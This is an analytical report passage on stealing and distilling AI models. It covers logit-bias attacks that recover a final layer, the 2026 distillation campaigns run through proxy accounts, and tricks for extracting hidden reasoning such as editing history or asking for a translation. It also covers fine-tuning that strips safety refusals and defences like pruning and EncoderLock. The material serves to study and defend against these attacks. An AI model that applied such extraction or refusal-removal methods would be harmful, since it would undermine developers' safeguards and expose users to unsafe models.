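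Large language models have far too many weights for this approach, but their scores can still expose part of the network. In the last step, the model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a weight matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, where h is the model's hidden dimension. A vocabulary often has tens of thousands of tokens, while h may be only one or two thousand, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

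For example, suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden dimension of two, and that W has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the internal numbers are (a, c), the scores are (a, c, a + c), so the third score is always the sum of the other two. However many sets of scores an attacker collects, only two will be linearly independent, so the attacker can infer that the hidden dimension is two.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this idea to commercial models. They collected more sets of scores than the largest plausible hidden dimension and used singular value decomposition to count the independent directions among them. The same calculation recovers the matrix W up to multiplication by an unknown invertible h × h matrix G. The attacker cannot distinguish W from WG, because a model with WG as its last layer and G⁻¹ applied to its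 internal numbers would return the same scores.

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to tokens of their choice, a feature called logit bias. An attacker could use this to push one token after another into the returned set, then correct for the bonus. For under $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and confirmed that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final matrix would cost under $2,000.

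OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. An obvious defence is to stop customers from combining logit bias with the returned probabilities, but this inconveniences honest developers who use both, for instance to compare the model's confidence in a fixed set of answers. The attack recovered only one layer out of many, and that layer can't answer questions on its own. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes distillation as the more practical threat to language models, because it requires no knowledge of the architecture and works with standard training software.

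Researchers have also made progress in recovering complete networks exactly, though only much smaller ones. At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented an attack that recovered nearly a million weights from an image classifier with four hidden layers, using only the labels it returned. The method relies on the network's use of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU gives the network decision boundaries made of flat pieces, and the angles between the pieces depend on the weights.

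Given this result, NIST's statement that exact extraction is impossible seems too broad. But the method cannot yet copy a commercial chatbot, which has at least a thousand times as many weights, a different architecture, and an interface that accepts only text, so an attacker who wants a chatbot has to distil it.

### The disclosures of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms and its ban on commercial access from China.

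| Company | Exchanges | Capabilities sought | Evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers for reinforcement learning; politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers; coding and data analysis; vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
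| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

DeepSeek is by far the best known of the three but accounts for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges, compared with nearly 80 per cent for MiniMax.

Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training data for a reasoning model. Others had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of various types and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

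The companies got around Anthropic's ban by buying access through proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic says it identified each company with "high confidence", in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same activity. The metadata on individual researchers is strong evidence if it is as described, but outsiders can't check it because the announcement doesn't include the underlying records. The count of exchanges also depends on how well Anthropic separated distillation from other traffic on the proxy networks. Anthropic had an interest in the conclusion, since the same announcement argues for restrictions on chip exports to China. The records are also better evidence of who asked the questions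 than of how much the answers contributed to any particular model.

Two other American companies made similar complaints on 12 February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of the summary users normally see. The prompts told Gemini to reason in the language of the question, which suggested an attempt to copy its reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It blames private companies and researchers around the world for such attempts, though The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* notes that Google named none of them.

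In a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work. OpenAI said Chinese developers had moved on from collecting reasoning to a longer process in which they generate synthetic data, clean it, and train their models to prefer the better answers. It said they also used unauthorised resellers to get around its controls.

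### Bought and diverted conversations

Anthropic's next report, in September, described much more copying. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), the largest campaign came from a group of operators affiliated with Alibaba, whom Anthropic linked to 151 million exchanges between May and July. That is about nine times the February total for all three companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* puts the peak at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts.

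The report also described indirect ways to get answers. Some laboratories bought transcripts from proxy services, which had saved customers' conversations without telling them. Others sent their own users' requests to Claude without the users' knowledge and kept the replies for training. Some of the material that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot passed to Claude contained sensitive information about individuals and large companies.

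A laboratory that buys transcripts of other people's conversations with a model does not need to query the provider itself. The provider sees only genuine users asking ordinary questions. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that companies may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily but that the trade in third-party conversations is much harder to catch.

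The American government supported the companies' account. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), also published in September, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says that they extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

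Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after DeepSeek released R1 that January. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. These problems don't show that the main accusation is false, but they are a reason to treat the lists with some caution.

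Anthropic's February announcement includes no response from the three accused companies. Martindale reported that the Chinese government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

### Whether it is an attack, and how much it helps

When a model is copied through distillation, its provider answers every query and is often paid for it, so "attack" here does not mean a break-in. Under Google's definition, the extractor uses legitimate access. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the large developers' industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation, though the training process is the same in both. OpenAI also accepts that distillation has legitimate uses, but objects to the use of its outputs to imitate its most advanced models.

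"Attack" seems a fair word for using stolen credit cards, stolen passwords and false identities, but it is a poor one for a customer who signs up under his own name and breaks a clause about training. American law may make a similar distinction. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* considers it an open question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets, and suggests that the fraudulent logins might fit more easily under the law against unauthorised computer access.

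Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books it had used to train Claude, and that OpenAI faces copyright suits. It asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own, and received no answer before publication. The comparison weakens the claim that learning from someone else's output is theft in itself, though it doesn't excuse the use of false accounts.

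The size of the benefit is also in dispute. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to the Chinese companies' work, which is rather weak reasoning because a company may spend heavily on something that helps only a little. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are uneven. A laboratory with no training process of its own for some skill can gain a great deal by distilling the leading model, and so catch up sooner. But most distillation, in its view, is fairly benign work in which a model helps to process and refine data the developer already has. Just Security, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign improved a model.

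Controlled experiments give a better idea of which outputs are valuable. *DistillGuard* tested nine ways of altering or reducing a model's output. Removing the reasoning lowered the student model's mathematics score from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent but did not affect its coding score. Anthropic did find an effect on software work, though smaller than the one in mathematics, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article on the company's October announcement. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8 per cent.

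The two results may differ because the coding tasks differed. Either way, a student model that never sees the full reasoning can still learn a good deal about programming, one of the main capabilities Moonshot and MiniMax sought.

### Query limits

A provider can cap how many questions each customer asks, but the cap has to be low to stop a determined copyist, since Liu and colleagues trained their surrogates on 1,000 responses. Many honest customers ask more questions than that. A company's help desk may do so every hour, and a programmer's coding agent can make hundreds of requests a day.

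A cap on each account would have achieved little, judging by the figures from February. The 16.5 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, or about 700 per account. Even at the peak of the Alibaba campaign, the average account sent only about 850 requests a day. A limit low enough to stop those accounts would also have stopped many legitimate ones, and the proxy service could have responded by opening more accounts.

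Providers can instead watch for signs of bulk buying. The American agencies suggest looking for accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and for personal subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. This burdens ordinary customers less, but a keen new user may also reach the maximum on the first day.

### Less detail in the answers

Removing probabilities from the output makes surrogates harder to train. The attack on the final layer still works but takes more queries, because Carlini, Paleka and colleagues found a version that needs only logit bias and the returned tokens. Removing probabilities also deprives honest users of a way to tell a confident answer from a guess. A language model's reasoning is now more valuable than its probabilities, and the large developers put considerable effort into hiding that reasoning in 2026.

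A model's reasoning can leak even if it is never shown, because the model needs access to its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, and a customer can try to persuade it to repeat what it wrote. One trick is to edit an earlier message so that the request looks innocent. 许 reports that customers who opened Anthropic API accounts after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the conversation history with its newest models. Older Claude models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones, so customers can't use them to reveal it. Classifiers look for other tricks, such as a request to translate the earlier reasoning into another language.

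Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that these methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more exact statement from the company, which refers to the number of reasoning tokens extracted. A hundredfold fall in that number could make the copies only moderately worse, because distillers still get the answers and, in many cases, summaries.

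OpenAI followed in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the company's testers extracted earlier reasoning in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and in 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. If a customer edits an earlier message, the interface now discards the reasoning that followed it. A separate program checks whether the model is leaking its reasoning through the instructions it sends to outside tools.

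O'Shei objects that customers pay for these reasoning tokens and need to see them. When an AI agent works alone for hours, its reasoning is often the first sign that something is going wrong, and a user who sees it may be able to stop the agent before it does damage. This seems a serious objection. A developer could partly address it by showing the full reasoning to customers whose identity it has verified, though those customers could then sell that reasoning.

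Blocking extraction attempts also affects honest users. 许 puts the false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifier below 0.1 per cent. At that rate, if one request in a thousand were an extraction attempt and the classifier caught every one, it would correctly block 1,000 requests in a million and wrongly block up to 999, so nearly half of the blocked requests could be honest. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so some honest customers will pay for requests that were blocked by mistake.

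According to 许, Anthropic gave up significant revenue by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of paying traffic, and complained that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing about distillers, because they are paying customers.

### Altered answers

A provider can give a suspected copyist answers that are bad for training instead of refusing to respond. Liu and colleagues tested three such methods, ADS, DOGe and Trace Rewriting, which change responses in ways meant to lower the performance of any surrogate trained on them. Google says its defences can degrade student models, and the American agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers.

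*Let Them Steal* (2026) proposes Knowledge Trap, a defence against attackers who choose each question based on earlier answers. It puts hints in the responses that lead such an attacker towards a prepared body of information. The attacker then spends queries on material that is of little use for training a surrogate. An attacker with a fixed list of questions would presumably not follow the hints.

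*DistillGuard* found most of the output defences it tested weak, and Liu and colleagues found that how well a defence worked depended on the attack. The agencies report that Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such defences.

Altered answers may also be the worst option for an honest customer whom the provider suspects by mistake. The customer could respond to a refusal by complaining or going elsewhere, but would have no reason to suspect subtly worse advice, perhaps about a medical or engineering problem. The provider could avoid much of this harm by changing only the reasoning and keeping the final answer correct, but this would do less to stop a copyist who trains on the answers.

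### Detection across accounts

Each question in an extraction attack can look innocent on its own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which thousands of people might reasonably write. It becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) makes the same point about statistical evidence, which may be weak in one query but accumulates over many.

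A hypothetical example shows why the provider has to connect the accounts. Suppose a crude test flags 5 per cent of ordinary questions and 6 per cent of a distiller's. An account that sends 700 questions would have about 35 flagged if it were honest and 42 if it were not. Chance alone moves these counts by about 6, so the provider can't tell the two apart. If the provider knows that 100 such accounts belong together, it can expect about 3,500 flags if they are honest and 4,200 if they are not. Chance moves these totals by only about 58, so a difference of 700 is clear.

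Providers connect accounts by looking for shared payment methods, related network addresses and synchronised activity. They also exchange information with each other, since a distiller banned by one company may move to another. According to 许, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

Honest users lose some privacy, because a provider that wants to trace accounts to named researchers must keep detailed records of what every user sends. Students at one university or staff at one company may also share a network address and ask similar questions at similar times, so a careless system could mistake them for a group of coordinated attackers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters often posed as them, so genuine students and small firms now have more to prove.

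Just Security argues that such defences can't solve the problem, because a blocked copyist loses little and can always try again. It recommends that the US government first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its export blacklist, then impose financial sanctions if they carry on. It acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April 2026. The bill would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible.

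### A copy with different weights

*Non-transferable Pruning* assumes that the extraction attacker has the victim's complete weights. This is nearly always wrong for an attacker who sees only answers. He does have complete access to the weights of his surrogate, which he can inspect, fine-tune or prune. But those weights started as the weights of a public model he chose, which may differ from the victim's in size and architecture.

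Ding and colleagues' pruning makes one particular set of weights resistant to fine-tuning, but that resistance doesn't appear in the network's answers on its permitted task. A surrogate trained on those answers therefore shouldn't acquire the resistance, and the attacker can fine-tune the surrogate as easily as any other network.

Other restrictions do affect the answers, but the attacker can avoid copying them by choosing his questions carefully. Suppose the owner forbids negative inputs, so the victim model returns 2x when x is zero or above and 0 when x is negative. An attacker who asks only about positive numbers and fits a straight line to the answers gets the surrogate f(x) = 2x, which lacks the restriction because it also returns 2x for negative numbers.

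Whether this helps him depends on the forbidden task. If the correct answer for negative numbers is also 2x, he has recovered an ability that the owner tried to remove. If it is −3x, his surrogate is wrong and he needs his own data. Similarly, a surrogate of Alice's face recogniser would be useful for another task only if the two tasks had something in common, and the public model it started from might already supply most of what the tasks share.

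Chatbot developers worry about a similar loss. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that prevent Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. A distiller who collects answers about programming does not need to collect refusals. Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can weaken such safeguards while preserving much of the model's ability.

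Some attackers do get the original weights. An attacker who recovers a small ReLU network exactly gets its weights apart from changes of order and scale, which leave zeros as zeros, so the pruning is copied too. *Hermes Attack* also recovers the original weights. The attacker profile in *Non-transferable Pruning* is fair for these cases. Some attackers fall in between, such as those who combine a device's answers with the part of its model that they can read. An owner may also want a surrogate to inherit a watermark that would identify it later.

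The worst-case argument for the profile still has some force, because an attacker with the full weights can also run the model and collect its answers. But Ding and colleagues define success by what happens when the attacker fine-tunes the protected weights, which leaves out the option of training a surrogate on those answers instead. Bob has this option too, because he can run as many images as he likes through his camera's network without a provider counting them.

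## How much data and computing the attacker has

Alice's weights are worth stealing only if they give Bob a better result than he could get without them. The from-scratch baseline is the accuracy he would reach by training a network from random initial weights on the same data. His gain over that baseline depends on his own data and computing as well as on Alice's network.

An attacker with plenty of data and computing power may not need the owner's weights. Ding and colleagues note that an attacker with abundant data for the new task can often train a network as good as the one he would get by adapting the owner's. An attacker with very little of either may be unable to use the stolen weights. A network won't learn much about a new task from ten labelled pictures, and fine-tuning a large language model takes hardware that most thieves don't own. Theft is therefore most useful to attackers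 who have enough data and computing power to adapt a network but not to build one.

For small image classifiers, data is usually scarcer than computing power, because one graphics card can both train such a network from scratch and fine-tune it. Sometimes there is too little data for a network trained from scratch to match a pretrained one. STL-10, a set of photographs, has only 5,000 labelled training images, and a network that Ding and colleagues trained from scratch on all of them did worse than one that had first learned from the similar CIFAR-10 photographs.

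Computing matters more as models grow. Facebook's vision model, which *Probe-Me-Not* uses in one experiment, took 2.6 days to train on 16 GPUs. A small company could afford that, at about 1,000 GPU-hours, but almost no one could train a large language model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes that even an attacker who could spend over a million dollars on GPU time could not train a model like OpenAI's gpt-oss from scratch. The from-scratch baseline is of little use for such models, because Bob's own attempt would get almost nowhere and even a badly damaged copy of the stolen model would beat it.

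*Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes a protection for published language models, points out that protecting a released model matters less against an attacker with far greater resources, who could train or repurpose a different one. This is a fair reason to leave rich governments and rival laboratories out of the threat model. It does not apply to the large group of attackers who can pay for fine-tuning but not for training a new model.

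The baseline also leaves out free public models, the most obvious alternative to theft. Suppose Bob would reach 65 per cent accuracy by training from scratch, 78 per cent by fine-tuning a public network and 80 per cent by fine-tuning Alice's. Stealing her weights would gain him 15 points over the baseline but only two over the public network. The public network also makes Alice's job easier, because she only has to make her own network no more useful to Bob than that one.

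### The area between two learning curves

A single comparison can mislead, because the gap changes with the amount of data. Ding and colleagues therefore draw two curves. One gives the accuracy of the fine-tuned stolen network for each number n of training samples, and the other gives the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on the same samples. Their measure, the area under the sample-wise learning curve or SLC-AUC, is the area between the two:

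SLC-AUC = ∫ [A_stolen(n) − A_scratch(n)] d(log n)

The area is positive if the stolen weights help on the whole and negative if they hinder. The data axis is logarithmic, so the step from 100 samples to 1,000 counts as much as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. This emphasises small datasets, where a stolen model is most useful.

Here is a made-up example.

| Training samples | Fine-tuned stolen network | Network trained from scratch | Difference |
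|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 65% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

On a base-10 axis, the rows are one unit apart. If straight lines join the points, the area is (0.30 + 0.15)/2 = 0.225 between the first two rows and (0.15 + 0)/2 = 0.075 between the last two, for a total of 0.30.

The same results give about 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1.00 with base 2, so a score means little unless the reader knows the axis scale. Ding and colleagues describe their axis only as logarithmic. Their most negative score is −2.36. If their samples ran from 1 per cent of a dataset to all of it, a base-10 axis would be two units long and every score would lie between −2 and 2, so they must have used a different base or a wider range of sample sizes. Their scores are comparable with one another when the target dataset and sample sizes are the same, but comparing them with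 scores from another paper requires checking the scale first.

A more serious weakness of the measure is that gains and losses cancel. If the stolen network were 20 points better than the baseline at 100 samples, equal at 1,000 and 20 points worse at 10,000, the area would be zero. Yet a thief with 100 samples would gain 20 points, and one with 10,000 would lose nothing because he could discard the stolen weights and train his own network. Alice should therefore look at the thief's largest gain at any sample size as well as the area. For the same reason, a very negative score is not much better for her than a slightly negative one, except as a margin of safety against a cleverer attack.

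### Three kinds of data an attacker might have

The attacker in *Non-transferable Pruning* has part of the forbidden task's dataset, and in the main experiments he fine-tunes on labelled examples from it. An attacker may instead have unlabelled examples of that task, or data from the task Alice built the model for.

| Data | What the attacker can do with it | Who could plausibly have it |
|---|---|---|
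| Labelled target data | Train a new head, or fine-tune the whole network | Anyone whose task has a public dataset, or who can pay people to label examples |
| Unlabelled target data | Adapt the network with methods that need no labels, or label the data by other means | The owner of a camera, who can record as many pictures as he likes |
| Source data | Check that a copied model still works, repair it, or train a surrogate | The developer's staff, a cloud administrator who can read customers' queries, or an extraction attacker who saves the answers |

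Anyone who can run the model can easily get source labels, because the model produces them. Bob can show his camera a thousand faces and record its outputs. These outputs don't label his target data, because Alice's network wasn't meant for his task, so he has to get those labels elsewhere. A general-purpose AI model could probably label many kinds of picture for him. But if a public model can do that accurately, he may be able to use it for the task itself instead of Alice's network.

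Attackers can get labelled target data for some misuse of language models for free. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) trained models to comply with harmful requests using 9,000 pairs of requests and answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset built for safety research. More specialised abilities are harder to teach. Wallace and colleagues had to combine public, internal and synthetic datasets to improve gpt-oss at biology, and they judged that assembling some of them took more expertise than a novice would have.

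### What the defender knows about the forbidden task

Alice needs data too. Ding and colleagues used 10 per cent of the forbidden dataset to decide which weights to prune, and a real vendor may not have that much. For example, she may not want her network to recognise military vehicles but have no pictures of them.

*Probe-Me-Not*, by Ding and colleagues, proposes EncoderLock, a method with separate versions for a defender who has labelled examples of the forbidden task, unlabelled examples, or only a description of it. In each case the attacker can only train a new head, using 10 per cent of the target training data.

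When she has labelled examples, Alice looks for weights that matter a great deal to the forbidden task and little to the permitted one. For each weight, she calculates how strongly a small change would affect the error on each task, and divides the forbidden figure by the permitted one. She picks the 100 weights with the highest ratios and retrains only those, so as to minimise

L = L_S + log(1 + α · L_S / L_T)

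L_S is the error on the permitted task, L_T is the error on the forbidden task, and α sets the strength of the second term. With α = 1,000 and L_S = 0.1, raising L_T from 1 to 4 lowers the second term from about 4.6 to 3.3. Training therefore favours higher error on the forbidden task, and the logarithm keeps this incentive from overwhelming the permitted task.

A network that does badly on the forbidden task with one head might still do well with another. So after each round, Alice trains a new head on that task from random weights, as an attacker would. If the new head still does well, she selects another 100 weights and repeats the process, for up to 100 rounds.

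Without labels, Alice can't calculate the error on the forbidden task, so she makes two altered versions of each picture, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. A useful network gives both versions similar features and gives different pictures different ones. She trains her network to keep doing this for permitted pictures and stop for forbidden ones, which reduces the differences a new head would rely on.

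If the attacker has only a description, she has to make the pictures. In the experiment, the language model GPT-4 wrote ten prompts about military vehicles, and an image generator turned them into 1,000 pictures. The team then measured which prompts had produced similar pictures and had GPT-4 replace those prompts so the set would cover more of the subject. After that, the method is the same as for unlabelled examples.

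The team tested all this on a network for classifying everyday objects, with a real collection of military vehicle photographs as the forbidden data.

| What Alice has | Accuracy on permitted task (%) | Attacker's accuracy on military vehicles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 96.59 | 60.55 |
| Labelled examples | 94.17 | 11.48 |
| Unlabelled examples | 93.43 | 18.34 |
| A description only | 92.86 | 23.69 |

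The description-only result is impressive, but it varies with the prompts and the quality of the pictures. The attacker reached 38.61 per cent accuracy with GPT-4's first set of prompts and 41.81 per cent with prompts that people wrote. Accuracy rose to 46.25 per cent when the image generator ran for 5 steps instead of 50, which made cruder pictures.

All versions of the protection also made the network noticeably worse at telling types of gun apart, a task Alice hadn't forbidden, but they had much less effect on its accuracy with ordinary vehicles. The team's explanation is that the original network recognised tanks by their gun barrels, and EncoderLock trained it to use other features.

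Labels can make a large difference when the two tasks are similar. In one test, Alice wanted a network that read house numbers in street photographs to fail on computer-generated digits. With labels, she cut the attacker's accuracy from 96.96 to 15.66 per cent, but without them she cut it only to 94.01 per cent. Labels didn't always help. On Facebook's vision model, the attacker's accuracy on military vehicles was 21.56 per cent when Alice used labels and 18.15 per cent when she didn't.

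An attacker who meets resistance may collect more data, so the team also tested attackers with up to the full forbidden training set. Their accuracy rose slightly but stayed low against both the labelled and unlabelled versions. The test didn't include the description-only version, which had the weakest protection on military vehicles.

More data therefore doesn't seem to be enough for an attacker who can only train a new head. Bob has the weights from his camera, so he could also retrain the network beneath the head. EncoderLock changed fewer than one weight in a thousand on average, and Bob might be able to repair such a small change, but *Probe-Me-Not* doesn't test this.

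The paper calls a network secure if an attacker can do no better with it than by starting from scratch, and if the permitted task has lost little accuracy, with a suggested limit of 2 per cent. All three pairs of digit datasets that the team checked met both conditions. The military-vehicle networks would not, because each lost more than 2 per cent on the permitted task. The team also built these networks from public ones, so an attacker could start from an unprotected original instead.

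### "Sufficient" computing and the computing tested

*Non-transferable Pruning* assumes the attacker has "sufficient computational resources". In the experiments, he fine-tunes for 30 epochs (passes through his data) on one NVIDIA TITAN RTX graphics card. He normally uses a single learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Ding and colleagues tried two smaller learning rates on one pair of digit datasets, and the pruned network's accuracy stayed at or below 32 per cent. They repeated each experiment five times, which guards against a lucky result but doesn't test a stronger attacker.

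Thirty epochs can be very little training when the attacker has few images. The team processed images in batches of 256 and updated the weights after each batch. With 500 STL-10 images, an attacker has two batches per epoch and makes about 60 updates in 30 epochs. Even with all 5,000 images, he makes about 600. Bob, with the camera's network on his own computer, could make 6,000 for little more than the cost of electricity. The tests show that pruning slows down an attacker who stops early, which is a weaker claim than the profile suggests.

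These experiments don't show whether longer training would defeat the pruning, but evidence from language models gives some reason to worry. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and many researchers have tried to make the refusals survive fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues applied each of six such defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then attacked the models by training them further. Each attack ran for three epochs, or 3,375 updates, at one of three learning rates. A separate model graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully useful).

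In all 72 runs, the defended model's harmfulness score was higher at the end than at the start, by 0.372 on average. On Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference to the final score. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and an undefended model finished at 0.528. In most runs the score rose during the first epoch, about when the undefended model's did, so the defences often failed to delay the attacker for long.

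The count of 72 out of 72 makes the defences look slightly worse than they were, since the smallest increase was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept the Zephyr model at or below 0.069 throughout, but that model was already less capable, scoring 0.425 on general questions compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr. In some other runs, the attacker got harmful answers but damaged the model. Qwen3 with VAA, for example, fell from 0.455 to 0.255 on the general questions, a poor result for anyone who wants a useful assistant. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once and acknowledge that three epochs is a limit, so they can't say whether VAA would have withstood longer training.

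The attacker's main advantage is that he moves second, since Alice has to fix her defence before she releases the model and he can then decide how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues recommend doubling the attacker's number of steps to see whether he does any better, a check taken from earlier research on attacks against image classifiers. If he does, the original test was too short. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly reports that, in outside tests, the best methods for trying to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from a model resisted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

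PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), prepares for longer attacks by simulating an attacker who takes many steps while Alice is still training the model. The paper argues that the model becomes more robust when the simulated attack is closer to the real one. This should help, but Bob can still take more steps than Alice simulated.

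### Putting a number on the budget

A threat model could avoid the word "sufficient" by stating a budget. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) does this in its definition of success. Leaving out some details about question formats and rounding, the condition is

max M(a(θ)) ≤ τ, over all attacks a in A(B)

Here θ is the protected model, A(B) is the set of attacks within budget B, M measures how well the attacked model performs the forbidden task, and τ is the highest score the defender will accept. Alice can't claim to have met this condition without specifying B. She also can't prove it by experiment, because she can try only a few of the attacks that B allows. Her tests can show only that she has failed, or that nobody has yet found a working attack.

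*Gradient Immunity* acknowledges that its attacker fine-tunes with far fewer resources than the developer used to train the model. The attacker also doesn't try to remove or retrain the protected part. These limits are reasonable for a first experiment, but the second excludes what a determined attacker would probably try first.

Companies' safety policies are often vaguer. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the policies of twelve AI developers and found undefined phrases such as "well-resourced" and "low skilled". The start-up Magic was an exception, describing an attacker with an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science, three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Zhang proposes five financial tiers, from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and separate scales for skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment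 and time. RAND's scale for weight theft has a similar entry for a single skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000.

Separate scales are useful because money buys some resources more easily than others. Bob might have a fast graphics card but no labelled data, while a hospital technician might have thousands of labelled scans but not know how to fine-tune a network.

### OpenAI plays the attacker

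The study by Wallace and colleagues assumes an unusually well-funded attacker. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a language model that anyone could then download and retrain. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, the second-highest of Zhang's financial tiers. They used OpenAI's own training software, which was probably better than what most attackers would have.

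The team mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity and gave it tools such as a web browser.

The retrained model improved substantially on many of the biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It improved very little at cybersecurity, where it had never refused and where most of its failures reflected general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools. Overall it remained below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be under its "High" risk threshold, though it about equalled o3 on a set of outside biology tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's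 Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the threshold in either area.

To estimate how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download, the researchers also compared it with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these was already about as good. This comparison follows the same reasoning as the from-scratch baseline but uses a more realistic alternative. The researchers didn't retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do without gpt-oss and overestimated how much it added.

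Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this kind of comparison. If every developer checks only that its model is at most slightly more dangerous than the last one released, the small increases can add up to a very dangerous model. They recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well.

The study also lists ways in which a real attacker might do better. Its specialised datasets were fairly small, its tools were simple, and it didn't restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. It therefore gives the result of one strong attempt, although its title refers to the "worst case".

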